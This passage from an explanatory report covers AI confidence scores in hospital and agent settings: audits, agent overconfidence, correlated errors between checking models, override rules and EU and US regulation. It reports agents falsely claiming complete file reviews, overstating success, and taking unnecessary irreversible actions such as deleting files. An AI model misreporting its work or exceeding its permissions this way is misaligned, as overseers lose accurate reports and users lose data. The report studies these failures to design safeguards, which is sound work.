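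Overall, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 65% of cases when CORA was wrong. In the mammography study, the corresponding figure is roughly 25% for inexperienced readers and 55% for very experienced ones, assuming the cases with wrong suggestions were as easy as the rest. This favours having clinicians answer before they see the suggestion, but the tasks and doctors differed too much for a firm comparison. Answering first also saves less time, because the clinician still has to work through every case.

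### Signs that users are misusing the score

To detect misuse, the hospital needs to log the clinician's first answer, the model's answer and confidence score, the final answer, and the time taken. It can then compare, at each score, how often clinicians accept the model's answers with how often those answers are right.

One failure is that clinicians accept every answer above a familiar confidence score. They may have learned that answers scored 90 or higher are nearly always right, and keep accepting them after a model update makes those answers less accurate. In the log, the acceptance rate would jump at 90, and clinicians would accept nearly all the wrong answers above that score after only seconds on each. An overall acceptance rate would not reveal this, since accepting most answers is reasonable when most are right. Where a law requires a person to oversee the system, a clinician who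 accepts answers this way provides little oversight.

People may also stop using the score after seeing the model make obvious errors. Poelitz and colleagues cite a study in which a system's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did. Li and Steyvers found that, with the overconfident score, people's general trust changed more after the system's errors than after its right answers. In the log, clinicians would accept answers at about the same rate at every score and start rejecting more right answers. Devic and colleagues describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that performed so poorly in practice that clinicians and nurses tried to keep it out of their decisions. Before retraining staff, the hospital should check whether the tool's scores still separate right answers from wrong ones, because retraining is the wrong remedy if the distrust is justified.

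It is harder to notice when clinicians become less careful themselves. They may examine a scan less thoroughly because they expect the model to find anything important, and the team's results will look good as long as the model is right. If clinicians log an answer before seeing the model's, the log would show those answers becoming less accurate, or quicker and less detailed. If they don't, the hospital can have them read some cases without the model and compare their accuracy with earlier results. It can also include past model errors in training sessions, where accepting one can't harm a patient.

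### Whether an imperfect score is better than none

In theory, a weak confidence score is better than none for someone who knows exactly how reliable it is, because they can give it the right weight or ignore it. Builders often defend weak scores by saying that some information is better than none, but the experiments show that people don't start out knowing how reliable a score is, and that they learn it from feedback only under good conditions.

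A flat score can then do harm. In the opening example, there are 290 cases on which only one of the clinician and the model is right. Suppose that without a score, the clinician looks at these cases again and picks the right answer in 70% of them. The team gets 680 + 203 = 883 cases right. If the application adds "95% confident" to every answer, the score gives the clinician no information about which answers are right. But if the clinician starts to follow the model every time because of it, the team gets 850 cases right, 33 fewer than without the score.

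The evidence supports showing an imperfect score when it ranks answers well on local cases and users can act usefully on a low one, such as by ordering a test or asking a specialist. A biased scale is less of a problem when users get quick feedback. A score used only to prompt extra checks is safer than one also used to reassure users. Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that even poorly targeted warnings can help people who have other sources to consult, but Poelitz and colleagues' result shows that this benefit is not guaranteed.

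If the score is flat or ranks answers only slightly better than chance, it is better to have clinicians record their own answer before seeing the model's, provided they are competent to give one. If they lack the knowledge to judge, as Steyvers and colleagues' participants did, the application should show evidence they can check, such as a laboratory result or the exact passage in a guideline. A longer explanation from the model is a poor substitute because it can increase trust without exposing errors.

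A hospital can test directly whether showing a confidence score helps its clinicians by using the comparison that Devic and colleagues recommend: people with no advice, people with advice but no score, and people with both. It can run the test on past cases, assigning clinicians at random and including enough known model errors. If clinicians accept 60% of wrong advice without a score, the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% requires about 100 decisions on wrong advice in each of the two groups that get advice. It requires more if each clinician contributes several decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. The hospital should also count how much right advice clinicians reject, since a score that makes them distrust all advice would pass a test that measured only how much wrong advice they accept.

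## Automatic decisions and safety-critical use

When software closes a case because the model's confidence score is above a threshold, no clinician has a chance to reject a wrong answer. The hospital also loses track of how often these answers are wrong, because its staff read only the cases with low scores.

### Why the review queue hides confident errors

In the worked example with a threshold of 95, the software accepts 830 of 1,000 answers, including 48 wrong ones. Staff review the other 170 and find 32 errors. The hospital knows about the 48 only because it checked every case during the test. In live use, staff would check only the 170, and the errors they found would not show how many wrong answers the software had accepted.

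The error rate in the review queue can fall while the system gets worse. Suppose an update raises the scores of 20 of those 32 wrong answers above the threshold. Reviewers now find errors in 8% of their cases instead of 19%, but the error rate among accepted answers rises from 5.8% to 8%.

To find the true rate, the hospital has to have people read a random sample of the accepted cases. Suppose it uses the stricter threshold of 99, where its test found errors in 2% of accepted answers, and the software closes 4,000 scans a month. The costs in the example allow an error rate of up to 5%. Each month, radiologists read a sample of the closed scans, and the hospital investigates if they find too many errors:

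| Scans audited per month | Errors that trigger an investigation | Chance of a false alarm if the true rate is 2% | Chance of an alarm if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 56% |
| 300 | 11 | 4% | 89% |
| 500 | 16 | 5% | 98% |

Auditing 100 scans would miss the change almost half the time. Auditing 300 would take 7.5% of the work of reviewing every closed scan and cause a false alarm about once every two years.

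The radiologists should record their own reading before they see the model's, because the mammography study showed that readers easily follow a wrong suggestion. If they miss one error in five, a true error rate of 5% looks like 4%, and the chance that 300 scans trigger an alarm falls from 89% to about 66%.

An audit measures the error rate but prevents few errors. At a 5% error rate, the software wrongly closes 200 scans a month, and an audit of 300 closed scans finds about 15 of them. If an accepted answer leads to an irreversible action, the hospital should at least audit its sample before that action takes effect.

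Audits also can't confirm very low error rates. By the same calculation as in the local test, showing that fewer than one in 10,000 accepted answers is wrong would take about 38,400 scans without an error. At 4,000 scans a month, radiologists would have to read every closed scan for nearly ten months. A safety claim that strict needs support from other safeguards.

### Ten steps marked 95%

Errors add up when a model acts as an agent, using tools to carry out a task in several steps. Suppose a task has ten steps that all have to succeed. The model gives each one a confidence of 95%, but each is right only 85% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chances that all ten succeed are

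$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$$

Over ten steps, an error of ten percentage points per step becomes an error of 40 points for the task. Software that checks the model's confidence in each step against a threshold of 90% would let all ten steps go ahead, although the task will probably fail. For the whole task to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

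The steps of a real task are not independent. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps in which the model had to build on its own earlier code. Models passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Because failures cluster, more tasks succeed from start to finish than the average pass rate per step would suggest. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of its steps, so if steps were independent it would complete an eight-step task about 1% of the time. It completed 18.5% of its attempts, although the tasks varied in length.

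If successes also cluster in the ten-step example, the chance of completing the task is between 20% and 85%, and the scores for the individual steps aren't enough to narrow that range. A builder therefore has to measure how often whole tasks succeed. Because the success rate is low after a failure, it also makes sense to check the work after each step, before the agent builds on a mistake.

### Agents that predict their own success

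An application can ask a model for the chance that the whole task will succeed, instead of scoring each step. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks from real software projects. One agent wrote the code, and a second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success before the work started, while it was under way, or after reading the finished code. In one version, the researchers told the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

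| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after reading the code | AUROC before the work | AUROC after reading the code | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. Reading the finished code did not help them separate good work from bad. The estimates made beforehand ranked the tasks slightly better, though with only 100 tasks the differences in AUROC could be due to chance. Perhaps reading the code did not help because plausible-looking code reassures the second agent. In one task, its estimate of success rose from 45% before the work to 82% after it saw the code, which then failed.

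Instructing the models to look for bugs reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For the GPT model, the instruction only lowered all the confidence estimates by about the same amount, and ordinary recalibration brought the ECE down to 0.01. For Claude Opus 4.5 and the third model, the estimates fell more on failed tasks, so the instruction may have added some real information about which tasks had failed.

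Confidence estimates made during the work were no better. In 97% of tasks, Claude's confidence fell as the work progressed, but it fell about as much in tasks that succeeded as in tasks that failed. A rule that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would therefore have stopped many tasks that went on to succeed.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports somewhat better rankings on a different set of 499 programming tasks, but all ten models tested on them were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models that reasoned did no better than those that didn't. In another experiment, models could accept or decline paid jobs, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. After some failures, several models earned more, mainly by accepting fewer jobs rather than by getting better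 at telling which ones they could do.

Confidence may become more useful near the end of a task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents' confidence predicted the outcome better after their last change of approach. But software monitoring an agent can't identify which change is the last until the task is over.

A high AUROC can also come from differences in the length of attempts alone. Agents in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) carried out simulated household tasks and stated their confidence at every step. An untrained model with seven billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.78 over all steps, but before the first step it gave exactly 50% for every task. Successful and failed attempts differ in length, so a score that depends only on the step number can have as high an AUROC as a real signal of failure. A builder who wants to stop failing tasks early needs an AUROC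 calculated from scores given at the same early step in every task.

Many agents give no percentage and just report that the work is done. In Zeng and colleagues' test, agents often reported a step as complete without mentioning any problem, and 57% of those steps failed, compared with 65% of all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more informative, since 26% of the steps it reported this way failed, compared with 43% of all its steps. Even so, about one in four of the steps accepted by software relying on those reports would have been a failed one.

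Agents may also misreport what they did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and used the record of their actions to check which files they had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final reply either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Software can detect unopened files without querying the model, by comparing the list of files with the record of the agent's actions.

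### Why a model is a poor safeguard against itself

Engineers often protect a dangerous process with several safeguards, so that an accident requires all of them to fail. An extra safeguard adds little if it tends to fail for the same reason as the first, and the same is true of requiring a second model to agree.

The same reasoning applies when a model checks its own answers. In the worked example, the score lets through 48 of 80 errors. Suppose the hospital adds a second copy of the model as a reviewer, and the copy also lets through 60% of errors. About 29 errors would get past both checks if the copy's mistakes were independent of the first check's, but all 48 would if the copy misreads the same scans for the same reasons.

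*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's self-assessment, its decision to submit and the consistency of its answers all come from the process being evaluated. It cites an analysis in which one model submitted work in every trial but solved only 44% of the tasks. Kaddour and colleagues' results show that having a copy of an agent check its work can add little. When the copy simply reviewed the finished code, it gave 72% of the failed tasks a success estimate of at least 70%. Telling it to look for bugs reduced that share to 45%, which is still far too high for a safeguard.

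Models from different companies are more independent than copies of one model, but a panel of them is still worth fewer independent judges than it has members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models on 1,000 items and found it was worth about two independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kaddour and colleagues found a more extreme result for predictions made before the work started. Their three models made the same prediction for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

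*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike. A hospital that upgrades both its main model and its checking model may therefore see fewer errors, but the two models may share a larger proportion of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that looking for contradictions between models cannot reveal a mistake they consistently share.

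In software development, tests provide a more independent check on a model's work. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), programming agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests exposed them. Agents that operated ordinary computer programs usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they had no comparable feedback.

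The test has to come from outside the agent, though. Zeng and colleagues found that the tests agents wrote repeated the agents' own misreadings of the requirements. In one task on secure internet connections, a successful Claude Opus 5.5 run used an established test suite to find and fix its bugs, while a failed Gemini 4 Argon run had tested its code against only one existing program.

### When a weak check is still worth having

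A builder could reply that few checks are fully independent and that even a weak one can save a lot of work. This is a good argument if other safeguards are strong enough to support the safety claim without the model's confidence score.

Suppose the hospital also compares every diagnosis with the patient's laboratory results, and this comparison catches 90% of the model's errors. Even if the confidence score caught none of the 80 errors in 1,000 cases, only eight would remain. If the hospital can tolerate ten, its safety claim doesn't depend on the score. It can then use the score to choose 170 cases for review instead of reviewing all 1,000. If the score works as it did in the test, about five errors remain. If it stops working after an update, reviewers spend time on the wrong cases, but the missed errors stay within the limit.

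The hospital would have to measure that 90% catch rate specifically on confident errors. Comparison with laboratory results might easily catch mistakes that the model already scores low but miss subtle ones that it scores high. If the comparison catches only half of the 48 confident errors, 24 remain and the safety claim fails.

The argument also fails if the hospital later relaxes the laboratory comparison because the score "already covers" some of the risk, since the safety claim would then depend on the score.

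### Tests and proposals in software and robotics

Software companies could use agents' confidence in the same way as the hospital. Kaddour and colleagues propose that a company automatically accept code with a high confidence estimate and send the rest to human reviewers. They tested the estimates such a system would use and found AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 after an ordinary review, so the estimates would have been a poor basis for it.

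Robotics researchers have built planners that use uncertainty to decide when a robot should ask for help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo, a 2023 system that uses conformal prediction for this. The language model scores possible next actions, and the software keeps every action that scores above a cutoff calculated from past tasks. The robot carries out the action if only one remains and asks a person if several do.

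Suppose someone asks a robot for "the cup" when there are two cups on the table. The model gives the blue cup 0.50, the red cup 0.45 and a plate 0.05. With a cutoff of 0.20, both cups remain, so the robot asks which one the person wants. If the person had asked for the blue cup, the model might have given it 0.95, and the robot would have picked it up without asking.

The cutoff comes from measured results, so this design does not assume that the model's confidence is accurate. It works less well over a series of actions, because each action changes the situation for the next choice. After a mistake, the robot may face a situation unlike any of the past tasks. According to the survey, this makes exchangeability, the main assumption of conformal prediction, less plausible. Researchers have developed versions that aim for a chosen success rate over the whole plan, but these still assume that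 new tasks resemble the old ones. The robot may also choose the right action but carry it out badly, for example by picking the right cup and dropping it.

A robot that asks for help too often saves little work. *CoFineLLM* (2025) addresses this by training the language model to produce smaller sets of possible actions. In its tests, robots needed help at substantially fewer steps than with earlier training methods. The software still applies conformal prediction after training, so the guarantee does not depend on the training's success. If the training fails, the robot should ask for help more often but not make more mistakes.

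SayCan, an earlier robot planner that the survey also describes, combines the language model's score for an action with a separate estimate of whether the action can succeed in the robot's current surroundings. An action needs support from both. The second estimate is based on what the robot has learned about acting in the physical world, so it can rule out actions that sound sensible but that the robot can't perform.

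### Rules that override the score

A confidence score estimates whether an answer is right or a task will succeed, not how much harm an action could do. A safety audit in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found 65 unsafe actions by agents. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. Many happened late in a long task, when the agent deleted files or freed up resources to keep going. Some of these tasks could still count as successes, so even an accurate estimate of success would not have prevented the damage.

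The software should therefore check what the action is before it looks at the score. For the hospital, the checks could run in this order:

1. If the action is on a list of dangerous or irreversible ones, such as cancelling treatment or deleting a record, send it to a person whatever the score.
2. If a required input is missing, or the case belongs to a group that the hospital has not tested, send it to a person.
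3. If the score is missing, unreadable or off the scale, send it to a person.
4. If the score is below the threshold, send it to a person.
5. If the software has already closed its maximum number of cases for the day, send it to a person.
6. Otherwise accept the answer, and add a random share of accepted cases to the audit.

The third check matters because some replies have no readable score. In Cacioli's test, most of GPT-oss-120B's replies had none. Software that treats a missing score as 100, or skips the comparison, would accept all of those answers.

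The daily limit reduces the damage from a fault that nobody has noticed yet. If the software normally closes about 130 scans a day, a limit of 160 leaves room for busy days. If an update made the model score every scan 99, the software would close 160 scans and send the rest to staff, who would notice the unusual queue.

Ordinary code should enforce these rules, and the agent should not have access to functions it should never use. For example, an agent without permission to delete patient records can't delete them, however confident it is. An instruction in the prompt is weaker, since the model may not follow it.

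Sending cases to a person works only if someone is available. If staff normally review 170 of every 1,000 cases and the model's provider has an outage, they have to review all 1,000 and may rush. The hospital should decide in advance which cases can wait and who will read the urgent ones. Lowering the confidence threshold to clear the queue would be the worst response, because it would let through more doubtful answers when staff have the least time to notice a problem.

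### European and American requirements

The European Union's AI Act has rules on human oversight and accuracy for high-risk AI systems, but they do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, sets their starting date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency dispatch. For high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, which include the law on medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

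Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The regulation covers aviation and machinery through those sectors' own laws. Future EU rules on AI safety components in aviation must take the Act's requirements into account, and the Commission must add matching requirements for machinery that apply by 2 August 2028.

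Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, even if the match has a high score, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

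Article 15 requires providers to state their system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 15* page also lists backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to make a system robust. Article 15 does not mention a model's self-reported confidence. A provider could not meet the accuracy requirement by quoting the model's average confidence, because that figure does not measure accuracy. For an application that closes cases automatically, the measured error rate among accepted answers would be much more informative.

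In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains which software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a device. The guidance is not binding, but it interprets four criteria set by law, and software must meet all four to be exempt.

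The hospital's software analyses medical images, so it fails the first criterion and counts as a device. Text-only software could meet that criterion but fail others. Software intended to replace or direct a professional's judgement fails the third criterion, and this would include software that closes cases automatically. Software that gives recommendations to patients also counts as a device.

The fourth criterion requires that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The FDA says software for urgent decisions fails this criterion, because users are unlikely to have time for this review and automation bias increases under time pressure. For example, software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from ordinary clinical data may be exempt, but software that predicts a heart attack in the next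 24 hours is a device.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA advises describing the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies in plain language, and showing the user any missing or unexpected patient data. A label that reads "95% confident" gives a doctor none of this information. Neither the FDA's advice nor the four criteria mention a model's self-reported confidence.
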